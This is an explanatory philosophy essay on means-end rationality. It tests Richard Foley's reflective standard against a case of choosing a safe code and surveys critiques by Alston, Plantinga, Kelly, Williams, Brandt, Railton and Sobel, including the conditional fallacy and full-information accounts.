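# Judging means-end rationality by what an agent would believe on reflection, and the problem of trivial means

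## Ends, means and three standpoints for judging an action

Instrumental rationality, or means-end rationality, consists in taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Way (2012), in *Rationality, instrumental*, gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for her to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to do nothing. Hardly anyone denies that this is part of practical rationality, the kind that concerns what people do. Some philosophers hold that it is all there is to practical rationality. This view is awkward for ethics because it implies that a person isn't irrational to refuse to act morally when doing so doesn't serve her ends.

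A "suitable" means could be one that works or one that the agent thinks will work. The two can differ because people are often wrong about what will work, sometimes through carelessness and sometimes through no fault of their own. The American philosopher Richard Foley developed an account that falls between these readings. On his account, an act is rational if the agent would believe, after careful reflection, that it is an effective means to the agent's goals.

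### Ada's safe

These possibilities differ in the following case. Ada wants to open a safe with a four-digit lock, so there are ten thousand possible codes, and only one works. She believes the code is 1234, but some time ago she changed it from that to 5678, and she would remember doing so if she stopped to think. Yesterday somebody else changed it to 9012 without telling her, so she couldn't discover that change by thinking, however long she tried.

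An end, or goal, is what an agent is trying to bring about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), philosophers sometimes use the term for an action (Ada's opening the safe) and sometimes for a state of affairs (the safe's being open). If a locksmith opens the safe, Ada gets the state of affairs without performing the action, though either would serve her purposes.

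A means is something the agent can do that helps to bring the end about. The most familiar kind is a cause, as when Ada dials and the bolt slides back. Walking over to the safe is also a means, because it fulfils a precondition for dialling, and so is shooing away a child who would otherwise jam the lock. Swinging the door back is a constitutive means, because it is part of opening the safe and doesn't cause the opening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of playing one measure of a sonata, which is part of playing the sonata.

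Means also differ in how much they contribute. A means is necessary if the end can't come about without it, and sufficient if taking it guarantees the end. If the lock is the only way in, dialling 9012 is necessary, and dialling it and pulling the handle are together sufficient. If there were also a good drill in the house, dialling 9012 would no longer be necessary. Many means are neither. For example, searching the desk for a slip of paper with the code on it is a means, even though it gives Ada only some chance of success.

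The definition also requires that a means be something the agent can do. Alston (1989), in *Foley's Theory of Epistemic Rationality*, a critical essay on Foley's 1987 book, uses the example of blood pressure. A healthy blood pressure furthers the goal of health, but nobody can bring one about just by willing it, so it would be odd to say a person uses her blood pressure as a means. The means are whatever she does to change it. Dialling 9012 meets this condition because Ada can easily do it, though nothing she knows would lead her to try.

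A means can be effective without being worth taking. Suppose that someone ought to take a job in Alaska and can either fly there or go by merchant ship for free. Flying is a sufficient means, but if the fare is more than she would earn, she presumably ought not to fly. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor will certainly give a patient a drug that relieves pain. A second drug would neutralise the first and then recombine with it to form a third, which also relieves the pain. Giving the second drug would be part of what caused the relief. Yet there seems to be no reason to give it, however little it costs, because the pain would go away without it.

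Necessary means can't be superfluous in that way, but they raise another problem. In an example from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book. He can't review it without accepting the commission, but if he accepts, he very probably won't write the review. Some say he shouldn't accept, because accepting is so unlikely to lead to a review. Others reply that he would then have duties he can't jointly fulfil, because he ought to accept and write the review but also ought to decline.

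### Having a reason and being coherent

The question "What would it be rational for Ada to dial?" can be about how her attitudes and actions fit together or about what she has reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates these two questions at the outset, and most of the confusion about cases like Ada's comes from treating them as one.

The first standpoint is whether an action fits the agent's intentions and beliefs, which is usually called coherence. Ada intends to open the safe and believes that she will open it only by dialling 1234, so dialling 1234 fits. If she had the same intention and belief but dialled 9012 on a whim, the safe would open, but something would still have gone wrong in her thinking.

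What Ada has reason to do may be a separate question. On one view, an agent's reasons depend on all the facts about her circumstances, whether or not she knows them, so Ada has no reason to dial 1234. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of her contains gin, when it contains petrol. Mixing the petrol with tonic and drinking it coheres with what she wants and believes, but if her reasons depend on all the facts, she has no reason to do it.

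Other views tie reasons to evidence, so it matters whose evidence is used. It could be the evidence available to the agent, to the person making the claim about her, or to a third person judging whether that claim is right. Ada's case shows that it can be unclear what evidence is available to the agent. A minute's thought would bring back her memory of changing the code to 5678, but it isn't obvious that the memory counts as available evidence before she recalls it.

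Whether an act is coherent also depends on how many of the agent's attitudes we consider. Suppose a man's strongest desire is for health, but out of habit he intends to smoke. Lighting up fits that intention but clashes with his attitudes as a whole.

We can also ask whether the end is worth anything. A madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war, and who knows which button will do it, is coherent in intending to press the button. He also has reason to press it if reasons come from what an agent wants, but presumably not if they come from what is of value. Ada's case avoids this dispute because the safe is her own and her wish to open it is ordinary, so all the disagreement about her concerns the means.

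### What she believes, what she would believe, and what is so

Foley distinguished three ways of deciding whether a means is a rational one to choose, and Alston sets them out with Foley's labels. Applied to the safe, they come to this:

| Standpoint | Dialling a code is rational if | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Radically subjective | Ada believes that dialling it is an effective means of opening the safe | 1234 |
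| Reflective subjective | Ada would believe this on reflection | 5678 |
| Radically objective | dialling it is an effective means of opening the safe | 9012 |

Foley declined to say which of these is the rational code. In a passage that Alston quotes, he writes that he doesn't think there is an answer to which general conception is the correct one, and that "each of the conceptions is plausible". Declining is reasonable because people judge what Ada does for different purposes, and which code matters depends on the purpose.

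If the purpose is to explain Ada's behaviour, she dialled 1234 because she wanted the safe open and thought that 1234 would open it. The other two codes don't belong in that explanation, because neither influenced what she did. Plantinga, in *Practical Rationality Initially Characterized*, also looks to the agent's beliefs. He holds that the rational act is the one the agent believes will serve his goal, even if another act would in fact serve it. To get water, a thirsty man should open the tap rather than go for a walk in the desert. But if he believed that the tap had no water supply and that the nearest water was in the Sonoran Desert outside Tucson, the walk would be rational. Plantinga says a person isn't irrational for making "a perfectly sensible mistake" about the best means.

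The word "sensible" refers to more than the man's actual beliefs. If only current beliefs counted, a silly mistake would be as good an excuse as a sensible one. Ada's mistake is a bit silly, because she changed the code herself.

A critic would tell her that, saying, "You changed it, think!" The criticism is fair because Ada already has what she needs to work out the code she should dial, 5678. It would be unfair to blame her for not dialling 9012, since no amount of thinking would have led her to it. Critics of this kind judge a person by what she could have worked out from her own resources, so the code that matters to them is 5678.

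Ada can also be her own critic. In *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others*, Foley describes one important sense of rational belief in terms of making oneself invulnerable to intellectual self-criticism. He is writing about beliefs, but the idea extends fairly easily to action. If Ada dials 5678 and the door stays shut, she will be baffled but will have nothing to reproach herself for. She will reproach herself, however, if she dials 1234 and then remembers.

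Advice is different again. A friend who saw yesterday's change should tell Ada to dial 9012, and it would be perverse to recommend 5678 on the grounds that she would have arrived at it herself. Alston makes a similar point with an investment. He says he would feel misled if someone told him what it would be rational for a certain person to believe about its worth, and it then turned out that the speaker meant only what that person would conclude on reflection, by that person's own weird standards of support. He takes this as a sign that in most contexts people understand talk of rational belief more objectively than Foley's reflective standard allows.

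The standpoints match the purposes only roughly. A friend who remembers the change to 5678 but doesn't know about yesterday's change will sincerely advise Ada to dial 5678. Actual advice therefore depends on the adviser's information, and it matches the facts only when that information is good. An explanation of why the door stayed shut, unlike an explanation of why Ada dialled what she did, also has to mention 9012.

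A well-informed onlooker can distinguish three codes, but Ada can't. If she asks herself which code she believes will open the safe, and then which code will open it, she gets the same answer twice, because she has only her beliefs to consult. Thinking harder can take her from 1234 to 5678, but she needs outside information to get to 9012. The reflective standpoint probably owes a good part of its appeal to this, because it sets a higher standard than acting on whatever an agent happens to believe, but one she could meet just by thinking.

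According to a reviewer of Foley's later book *Working Without a Net*, Foley also allows for the perspectives of experts in the agent's community and of an objectively knowledgeable observer. A critic can also vary the goals, considering everything the agent wants or only her wish to have accurate and comprehensive beliefs. On Foley's view there are many notions of rationality, one for each combination of perspective and goals.

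### The reflective test

The reflective test applies the middle standpoint to action. All else being equal, it is rational for an agent to perform an act if the agent would believe, on careful reflection, that the act is an effective means to an end it has.

The wording closely follows a formula from Foley's 1987 book, which Gava reproduces in the lecture slides *Theoretical philosophy*. In that formula, the agent is "ideally reflective". Elsewhere in the book, in a passage that Alston quotes, the agent only takes time "to reflect carefully". Ideal reflection sounds much more demanding than careful reflection, though a minute of reflection would be enough for Ada.

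The opening clause, "all else being equal", excludes cases like the flight to Alaska, where an act is an effective means to one end but ruinous for the others. It also excludes Ada's blowing up the safe with the contents inside.

The test depends on what the agent would believe on reflection, so the agent needn't actually reflect. Ada could dial 5678 because it is her favourite run of digits, without thinking about the lock, and her act would still pass. The formula also uses "if" rather than "only if", so passing is enough for an act to be rational in this sense, but an act that fails might be rational in some other sense. Dialling 1234, for example, is rational when judged by current belief.

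An action can also pass the test without succeeding. Dialling 5678 passes even though it doesn't open the safe. Dialling 9012, the only code that works, fails because nothing Ada could think of would lead her to believe that it works. A defender of the test will accept both results, since reasonable choices sometimes turn out badly and foolish ones sometimes turn out well.

On reflection, though, Ada is certain that dialling whatever code opens the safe would open it, and she is less certain that dialling 5678 would. No means could be more effective than dialling whatever code opens the safe, but recognising this brings her no closer to knowing which four digits to dial.

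## Foley's account: what the agent would think effective after careful reflection

In *The Theory of Epistemic Rationality*, Foley (1987) mainly wanted to explain when a belief is rational. He used the general formula that a rational person pursues his goals in a way he would think effective on careful reflection. The test for actions like Ada's comes from this formula.

Foley calls this an "Aristotelian" conception. The label is a little unfortunate, because Plantinga, in *Bayesian Coherentism and Rationality*, reserves "Aristotelian rationality" for the power of reason that makes human beings rational animals. He groups Foley's idea with what the sociologist Max Weber called *Zweckrationalität*, the rationality of someone who pursues his goals in ways calculated to achieve them. He also suggests naming it after Jacob, the Old Testament patriarch better known for cunning than for integrity.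 The name fits because the general formula puts no limit on what the goals may be.

### Believing as a way of getting at the truth

Foley turns the formula into a theory of belief by supplying the goal of now believing what is true and not now believing what is false. A belief is epistemically rational (rational as an attempt to get at the truth) if and only if the person would think, on careful reflection, that holding it is an effective means to that goal. The "only if" makes this stricter than the test for action.

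Foley's goal includes both having true beliefs and avoiding false ones, because a person could achieve the first alone by believing everything and the second alone by believing nothing. The word "now" limits the goal to the accuracy of a person's present beliefs. Suppose that a student of ordinary ability would study much harder, and end up knowing far more, if she thought she was brilliant. Believing this would not serve Foley's goal, because it would not make her beliefs more accurate today. She may still have a nonepistemic reason to believe it, and Foley discusses such reasons in a separate chapter.

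According to Foley, reflection would support a person's belief if and only if he has an "uncontroversial argument" for it. On reflection, he would regard such an argument as likely to be truth-preserving (likely to lead to a true conclusion if its premises are true), and he would find no good reason to be suspicious of its premises. The argument has to be uncontroversial only for him, so it doesn't matter if everyone else would reject it. Without some condition of this kind, every belief might pass the test, since anyone who holds a belief takes it to be true.

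Ada has an uncontroversial argument that the code is 5678. Its premises are that she remembers changing it to 5678, that she hasn't changed it since, and that nobody else has touched the lock. The last premise is false, but she could reflect for a week and find nothing against it. Her argument for 1234 is that she once set the lock to 1234. That argument is controversial for her, because she would remember the later change if she thought for a minute.

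Arguments have to start somewhere, so Foley allows a limiting case in which a person would, on reflection, take the mere fact that she has a belief as sufficient reason to have it. Ada's belief that she remembers changing the code may be one example. Having the belief is no longer sufficient reason if she believes something else, at least as confidently, that she would take to undermine it. Foley calls the chapter on this theory "Subjective Foundationalism". The theory is foundationalist because arguments start from beliefs that need no further argument, and subjective because the person's own standards determine which beliefs those are.

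### Which goals, and whose perspective

For most of the 1987 book, Foley presents this as *the* purely epistemic conception of rationality. He retracts this when he declines to name any one conception as correct and says that calling this one "purely epistemic" is "a matter of stipulation". Alston expects readers to find the remark about the label disingenuous, because the rest of the book relies heavily on that label. He still welcomes the admission, because if no conception is the correct one, critics can ask what each is good for instead of searching for the correct one.

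In his later book *Working Without a Net* (1993), Foley makes the admission part of his theory, because anyone who calls a belief or an act rational must first settle whose perspective and which goals to judge it by. According to Bernard Kobes's review, Foley doesn't treat rules or virtues of rationality as fundamental. Presumably, a rule such as "check your sources" is justified only if it appears to serve the goals in question.

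Suppose Ada has promised her sister not to open the safe alone, and she cares more about keeping the promise than about the safe's contents. From her own reflective perspective, dialling 5678 is rational relative to the goal of opening the safe, but not relative to everything she wants. Now suppose that this model of safe shuts down for a day after one wrong code, which any locksmith knows and Ada doesn't. From the locksmith's perspective, she should telephone round before trying a code, even if opening the safe is all she cares about. These verdicts are consistent because each is relative to a different combination of goals and perspective.

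The theory leaves some details open and gives no rule for filling them in, so two people who seem to disagree about whether Ada is rational may have filled them in differently. This will disappoint anyone who hoped a theory of rationality would settle such disputes. But it would be odd if one verdict suited Ada's sister and the locksmith equally well.

### What speaks for the reflective standpoint

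Foley's pluralism is compatible with the reflective standpoint being especially useful, and there is a good case that it is. This standpoint lets people distinguish carelessness, as in dialling 1234, from bad luck, as in dialling 5678, which they want to do whenever they look back on a decision that went badly.

Foley's account doesn't automatically blame people who fall short of its standard. Foley says that a person whose belief isn't epistemically rational for him may still have been as good an epistemic agent as he could have been. If the room is filling with smoke and Ada dials the first code that comes into her head, she does something she wouldn't favour on reflection, but no sensible person would reproach her for not stopping to reflect.

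The other attraction is that the standards are the agent's own. First Things' *Irrationality and Intellectual Flaws* quotes Foley's later description of rationality as "living up to one's own deepest intellectual convictions and standards". A critic who appeals to Ada's own standards doesn't first have to persuade her to accept them. Foley accepts that a person can meet this demand and be wrong about nearly everything. Even a brain in a vat, with massively unreliable opinions, could be rational in his sense, since it is in Ada's position with regard to 9012 on a much larger scale.

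Alston suspects that some of this appeal comes from Foley's assumption, in many passages, that the epistemically enlightened would approve of most people's deepest standards. If they would, holding people to their own standards gives much the same results as holding them to good standards, and it is hard to tell which makes the view attractive. Cases in which people have bad standards are therefore the better test, but two other objections arise even when the standards are good.

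### Whether a belief can be a means at all

Alston objects to treating believing something as a means, because people can rarely, if ever, adopt a belief at will. Foley anticipated this difficulty. He replies that people ordinarily have some indirect control over what they believe, and that his account doesn't presuppose voluntary control. On his view, if someone can't help believing something, we shouldn't praise or blame him for it, but the belief may still be rational or irrational.

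For Alston, the problem is more basic than whether we can be praised or blamed. If I can't effectively decide whether to do something, it makes no sense to describe me as choosing it in pursuit of a goal. He illustrates this with blood pressure. A belief bears on the goal of truth much as blood pressure bears on health, and in his view neither is a means.

One answer is to deny the premise and hold that beliefs are under direct voluntary control. Bondy defends this claim, despite criticising the instrumental view of epistemic rationality. Alston himself offers a less ambitious answer, which is to say that a belief has instrumental value, as a healthy blood pressure does, and stop calling it a means. He thinks this would change nothing of substance in Foley's account, so the objection is mostly to the way Foley presents it.

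This objection doesn't count against the test for action, because Ada can choose whether to dial. Here the general formula suits actions better than the beliefs Foley wanted it for.

### The right answer for the wrong reason

Alston argues against Foley using a case from the philosopher Roderick Firth. Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson have the same evidence about a crime. Holmes reasons from the evidence to the conclusion that the coachman is guilty. Watson ignores it and reaches the same conclusion because he thinks coachmen generally have criminal tendencies. If Watson reflected, he would find an uncontroversial argument for his conclusion in the evidence, so on Foley's account his belief is as rational as Holmes's, even though it looks like a clear example of irrationality.

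Foley agrees that something is wrong with Watson, but he tries to explain what it is without considering where the belief came from. He defines a stronger status, "doxastic" rationality, which also requires Watson to believe that a particular argument for the coachman's guilt is good. That belief must be epistemically rational for him, and the argument must roughly resemble one that really is good. Watson, as Firth describes him, has no view about any such argument, so his belief in the coachman's guilt is not doxastically rational.

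Alston replies by supposing that Watson does hold the missing view. Watson could believe that the evidence makes a good argument against the coachman, but ignore that belief just as he ignores the evidence, and still leap to his conclusion out of prejudice. The same reply works against any condition on what Watson currently believes, because a person can have all the right beliefs and still have formed one of them badly. It is hard to see how to avoid this problem without appealing to the belief's source.

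Foley also answers that we are criticising a flaw in Watson's intellectual character or cognitive equipment, not the belief. Alston doesn't see why judging how a person came by a belief isn't a way of judging the belief. Foley's own test, whether Watson would find a good argument on reflection, also depends on something beyond the belief itself.

He seems right about that, though the two judgments have different uses. When somebody hasn't yet formed an opinion, we may want to know which opinion his evidence supports, even though there is no belief whose source we could inspect. When we are choosing a senior executive, we want to know how the candidates actually form their beliefs, and we should rate a candidate lower if he ignored good evidence and got the answer right by luck.

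This objection applies fully to action. Ada passes the reflective test even if she dials 5678 only because it is her favourite run of digits. Her reason doesn't affect what she should dial, but it matters a good deal to whether she acted rationally, and anyone thinking of trusting her with another lock should want to know it.

The obvious repair is to require that the agent act *because of* the considerations she would endorse on reflection. Causation alone isn't enough for this, as an example from Bondy's doctoral thesis at McMaster University shows. A driver holding hot coffee comes to believe that he is about to have an accident. The belief makes him spill the coffee and burn his hand, so he comes to believe that he has burned it. The first belief helped to cause the second, but it isn't his reason for holding it. Similarly, Ada's sudden memory of the code might startle her so that her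 finger slips and happens to enter 5678. The memory would cause her to enter the right digits without being her reason for entering them.

### Bad standards and fixed delusions

Alston imagines a woman whose deepest standards are poor because she trusts her intuition far too much. She believes that a certain man is untrustworthy because he habitually betrays confidences. Her basis for thinking he betrays confidences is her belief that she can tell such things just by looking at people. On reflection she would think this last belief needs no further support, so her low opinion of the man is rational on Foley's account. If he does betray confidences, she even meets Foley's conditions for one kind of knowledge, though she is right only by luck.

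Foley can drop the claim about knowledge and keep his account of rationality, but Alston then asks why anyone would care whether a belief is rational in this sense. All of a person's beliefs could be rational in this sense even if most of them were false. Since the goal is truth, Alston would rather know whether a belief is true, or likely to be true on the evidence, or formed on adequate grounds. He ranks Foley's notion below all of these, and just above whether the person currently finds the belief acceptable. He thinks we can learn from it, at most, how consistent and single-minded a person is, which matters little to the epistemic goal.

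The ranking depends on his assumption that a way of evaluating beliefs is interesting only in proportion to its bearing on truth. The parallel assumption about action is that we care about an agent's choices only in proportion to how often they succeed. Someone hiring a locksmith probably takes that view. But people also want to know whether a failure was the agent's own doing and whether he would act differently if he thought again, and his conclusions on reflection are important to both questions.

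Plantinga gives a more extreme example, borrowed from Descartes, of a man who believes, because of a brain disorder, that his head is a hollow ball of thin glass. He never goes out without wrapping it in cotton batting and putting an oversize football helmet on top, and he won't walk under oak trees when acorns are falling. Given his belief, this behaviour makes sense as a way to avoid getting his head smashed. The belief may also be rational in Foley's sense, because the man would keep it, and hold it even more firmly, however much he reflected.

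Plantinga uses the story to make a limited point about warrant, his term for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge when there is enough of it. The man's belief is rational in Foley's sense but plainly has little or no warrant, so that kind of rationality isn't enough for warrant. Plantinga grants that Foley never claimed it was. Foley could therefore readily accept the point without giving up his 1987 theory.

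The case is more troublesome for the test for action, because wearing the helmet passes. Suppose a second, less ill man has the same delusion, but an hour's quiet thought would rid him of it. On reflection he wouldn't think the helmet an effective means to anything he wants, so his wearing it fails the test. The test therefore counts the milder case as irrational and the severe case as rational, which would be the wrong way round if rationality meant general good sense. The result is acceptable only if the test measures something narrower, the gap between what a person does and what his own thinking would lead him to do, which exists only for the second man.

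A defender could turn to the 1993 theory and judge the first man from the perspective of doctors. From that perspective the helmet is useless, which is the verdict most people want. But this verdict comes from the doctors' knowledge, not from the man's own reflection. It seems better to say that the test does not measure sanity. Plantinga himself lists sanity, the absence of malfunction in a person's rational faculties, as a separate variety of rationality, and a man can lack it while matching means to ends very carefully.

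### Reasons to believe what one doesn't want to know

In 2003 Thomas Kelly argued against the idea that epistemic rationality is instrumental rationality in the service of a person's cognitive goals. As Bondy summarises the main argument, people sometimes don't want to achieve the epistemic goal, and then taking the means to it can't be instrumentally rational for them. If epistemic rationality were a kind of instrumental rationality, it wouldn't apply to them either, yet it seems to. Suppose a woman has recorded a football match and is trying not to find out the score before she watches it. A neighbour shouts the score over the fence. She now has excellent reason to believe that her team lost, though she was hoping to avoid a true belief about the result.

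One response is that Foley defines the purely epistemic point of view partly by the goal of truth, so we can judge her belief from that point of view whether or not she shares the goal. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan, who thinks that all good reasons are instrumental, also allows that we can judge means to ends we don't care about. But on Bondy's reading, he holds that a person has no epistemic reason to believe anything unless she has an epistemic goal.

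That last claim is hard to reconcile with the football case. A father who is trying to lose at chess to his small daughter can agree that he has made a bad move, judged by the goal of winning, and not care, because he had no reason to make a better one. The woman can't dismiss the neighbour's news in that way. If she went on believing that her team had won, she would be making a mistake, and her wish to stay ignorant wouldn't excuse it. The response therefore explains how we can assess her belief, but not why the evidence gives *her* a reason.

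Kelly's argument doesn't apply directly to action, because reasons for taking a means are supposed to depend on having the end. If Ada no longer wants the safe open, nobody expects her to keep dialling. But the argument does bear on the beliefs that her choice of means relies on. Harvey Siegel, another critic Bondy discusses, argues that a means is rational only if the evidence makes it rational to think the means is a good one. So instrumental rationality depends on a rationality of belief that isn't itself instrumental.

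Bondy argues that denying this leads to a vicious regress. Suppose, for example, that dialling 5678 is rational only if Ada rationally believes that it will work. If rational belief is also a matter of taking effective means to the truth, she must rationally believe that holding *this* belief is an effective means. That belief needs the same support, and so on without end.

Foley's formula stops the regress at the first step because it requires only that Ada would hold the belief on reflection, not that the belief be rational. For the same reason, it counts the man with the glass head as rational. To exclude him, a defender would have to require the belief to be rational as well as reflective. The defender would then need an account of rational belief, and if that account were also instrumental, the regress would start again.

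### Finding out what someone would conclude

Alston notes that Foley doesn't defend his notion as easier to apply than more objective ones, and thinks he is wise not to. It can be hard to know whether a person's grounds are adequate, and one might hope that it is easier to know what the person would think of them. But to know whether a belief is rational in Foley's sense, we would have to know the outcome of a long and highly artificial course of thought, one that leaves the person's initial beliefs and standards as they were and continues until further thinking would make no difference. Few people have ever done this, so in most cases we would have to guess the outcome.

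It is easier to find out what an agent would think on reflection when the action is simple. If Ada's friend wants to know what number she would dial on reflection, he can tell her to stop and think, and a minute later she will say 5678. The difficulty grows with the size of the decision. Someone deciding whether to leave her job might go back and forth for months, and neither she nor anyone else may be able to say what she would conclude after careful reflection.

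## How much reflection counts, and what it may change

After a minute's thought, Ada would switch from 1234 to 5678, but no amount of thought would lead her to 9012. Both claims depend on what counts as reflection. If reflection meant considering a choice while knowing every relevant fact, Ada would know about yesterday's change, and the reflective test would favour 9012.

Foley keeps reflection close to what the agent already believes. Other philosophers let it improve her reasoning, correct her false beliefs, or give her complete information. Most of them were writing about reasons for action or about what is good for a person, so they ask what someone would want rather than what she would think effective. But they too must decide how much reflection may add. Adding more is attractive because it can change desires in ways that seem obviously for the better. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information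 Theories of Individual Good*, observes that a thirsty man would no longer want the liquid in a glass if he learned that it was poison.

### Williams and the bottle of petrol

The example of petrol mistaken for gin comes from *Internal and external reasons*, an essay by the English philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams finds it very odd to say that a man who makes this mistake has a reason to drink the petrol. But if the man does drink it, his desire and belief explain the act just as they would if the bottle had contained gin.

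Williams denies that the man has a reason to drink, even though we can explain why he drinks. He thinks a person's reasons also have to do with what that person could conclude by deliberating, and that a desire gives no reason for an act if the agent is wrong to think the act would serve it. Williams adds that the man is still acting rationally relative to his false belief.

By this standard Ada has no reason to dial 1234 or 5678. She may have a reason to dial 9012, because Williams allows that people can have reasons they don't know about, if the unknown fact bears fairly closely and immediately on what they do. If the connection is more remote, we should say only that they would have a reason if they knew. He leaves open how close the connection must be.

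Williams, then, is much less forgiving than Foley about facts. He ties an agent's reasons to her motives. In a later formulation, quoted in Robertson's *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* (2003), a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach the conclusion to do it by "a sound deliberative route" from motivations he already has. Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story, comes from a family of soldiers who insist that he join the army. He hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated. Williams concludes that Owen has no reason to enlist, whatever his family thinks.

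Williams allows deliberation to be long and indirect, but he doesn't count merely discovering that an act would cause an end as practical reasoning. Someone reasons practically when she concludes that one way of getting what she wants is the cheapest or most pleasant, arranges two ends in time so that she can have both, or decides what would make for an entertaining evening. She may also imagine an outcome more concretely and lose her desire for it, or acquire a new one. Deliberation can therefore remove the motives she started with, whereas Foley's formula covers only means to goals that the agent has.

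### Full information

The American philosopher Richard Brandt applied reflection to the desires themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), one proposal drawn from his 1979 book is to ask what a person would want after completing "cognitive psychotherapy". Roughly, this means vividly and repeatedly bringing the relevant information to mind and seeing which desires last.

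Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be doomed. With full information, she would presumably no longer want to marry him. Brandt's procedure thus assesses her end, but not whether proposing to him is a good way of getting him to marry her.

The idea of full information is older than Brandt. Robertson quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, for whom a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, the consequences of every course open to him. David Sobel, one of the main critics of such accounts, objects that the simplest reading implies that learning is never good for anybody, because a person who already knew everything would not want more information. Yet ignorant people are the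 ones who would benefit from learning.

### How reflecting can change the thing judged

This is an instance of the conditional fallacy, which Shope (1978) named in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*. Shope found it in the work of several leading philosophers, for example in John Rawls's definition of "good".

On some accounts, a thing has a feature if and only if it would respond in a certain way under special conditions. But being under those conditions may change the thing, and even whether it has the feature. We commit the fallacy when we use the changed thing's response to judge whether it had the feature before the change.

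Suikkanen, in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, illustrates this with a shy chameleon that blushes red whenever anyone looks at it. If a thing is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers in daylight, then the chameleon is red even while it sits unobserved and green on a leaf. The same problem arises with a squash player, an example borrowed from the philosopher Gary Watson. The player has just lost a match, and if he crosses the court to shake hands, he will lose his temper and hit the winner. A fully rational version of him would be calm and would shake hands, but it would be a bad idea for the actual player to try.

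Another version concerns belief, which matters here because the reflective test is about what an agent would believe. Brogaard and Salerno, in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, discuss an argument of Plantinga's against defining truth as what ideally rational people would believe in ideal circumstances. Roughly, nobody in ideal circumstances would believe that the circumstances were not ideal. The definition therefore implies that the statement that circumstances are not ideal can never be true, though for most of us it plainly is.

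The reflective test has the same weakness. Suppose Ben, who deliberates about everything, wants for once to order a meal without deliberating. If he opens the menu and points at the first dish he sees, he will succeed, so pointing is an excellent means to his end. To apply the test, we imagine him reflecting carefully on whether pointing would be effective. By the time he finishes, he has deliberated and knows it, so he correctly believes that pointing would no longer work. Pointing therefore fails the test, as does everything else he could do.

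Ben's goal is unusual, but a deadline has the same effect. If a train leaves in two minutes, running is an effective way to catch it. A traveller who first spent ten minutes reflecting would rightly conclude that running was by then useless.

Requiring less of the reflecting agent sometimes helps. Robertson points out that Williams asks what the agent could conclude if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well from her own motives, not what a fully informed person would do. Someone who needs to look something up can know that she is ignorant of it, which gives her a reason to go to the library. Sobel calls such a reason "fragile" because she would lose it on becoming ideally informed, and he thinks that such reasons count against Williams. One of his examples is a food that people are glad to have tasted once but never want to taste again. Robertson replies that a person could learn this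 about the food without tasting it, and could try it for that reason.

Sobel also suggests that some reasons may be "superfragile", meaning that nobody can have them and act on them at the same time. Robertson replies that this is logically compatible with Williams's claim. Williams holds that if someone has a reason, it's possible for her to act on it after sound deliberation, which doesn't imply that she could have the reason and act on it at the same time. Similarly, some philosophers think a table made from one piece of wood could have been made from a slightly different piece, though it couldn't have been made from both.

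To refute Williams, a critic needs a case in which the agent has a reason that no version of her who deliberated soundly would act on. Robertson offers one, which she admits is contrived. Emma's brain makes her incapable of sound deliberation. A pill would cure her, but it causes extreme and eternal pain in anyone who can deliberate soundly even once. Emma seems to have a reason to take it, but any version of her who could deliberate soundly would refuse. Robertson isn't sure whether Emma really has this reason. Ben's case is at least as awkward for the reflective test, since even a little deliberation defeats his goal.

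### Taking advice from an improved self

Peter Railton, another American philosopher, avoids much of this trouble by asking what the improved self would want for the actual self. He defines a person's good as what that person would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he contemplated his present situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. Lonnie, a dehydrated tourist in Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986), can drink milk or water. Whatever he believes, water would make him feel better and milk would make him feel worse. The informed Lonnie needn't be thirsty himself, as long as he can see what would be good for the actual Lonnie.

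The philosopher Michael Smith uses the same device in his account of reasons and calls it the advice model. He contrasts it with the example model, on which the agent does whatever his improved self would do. On the advice model, the improved squash player knows about the actual player's temper and so wants him not to cross the court.

To apply the device to the reflective test, we imagine a Ben who has reflected and ask him about the Ben who hasn't. The reflective Ben believes that the unreflective Ben will order without deliberating if he points at the first dish, so pointing passes the test. Similarly, the traveller's adviser recommends running. Foley's formula can be read this way, provided the belief it mentions is about the act as the agent would actually perform it.

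The improvement raises a puzzle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Bedke has asked why a more rational self would have any desires about what the actual self does. This is less of a problem for the reflective test, because its adviser needs only a belief about what would be effective and doesn't have to care whether Ben gets what he wants.

It is harder to say how the advice could reach the agent. Ben can't consult his adviser without deliberating, so he can't use the test to decide what to do, even though it now gives the right verdict on him. Ada could use it just by stopping to think. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, finds a related limit in Railton's account. He argues that the informed self can reasonably want the actual self to acquire a desire only if there is a rational way to acquire it, which depends on what information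 the informed self could reliably convey to the actual self.

Critics also doubt whether advice from an improved self is still connected to the agent's own motivation in the way Williams wanted reasons to be. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, thinks it is, because the adviser is too closely tied to the actual agent's psychology to supply any other kind of reason.

### Whether anyone could know enough to advise

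To say which life would be best for someone, an adviser has to know what each possible life would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this requirement makes the whole approach "unworkable", because a person may be able to learn some things about a life only by living it.

Suppose the adviser lives all the lives in turn and remembers them. By the time she tries the life of a villager who has never left his valley, she has already been a banker and a sailor, so she can't discover what the valley is like to somebody who has known nothing else. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next, her judgements at different times may conflict, and she needs a way to combine them that doesn't favour one life's outlook over another's. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate on the forum LessWrong, calls these two versions the "serial"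 and "amnesia" agents. Sobel, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, says that the limitations full information removes have a fundamental role in shaping how we are able to value things at all.

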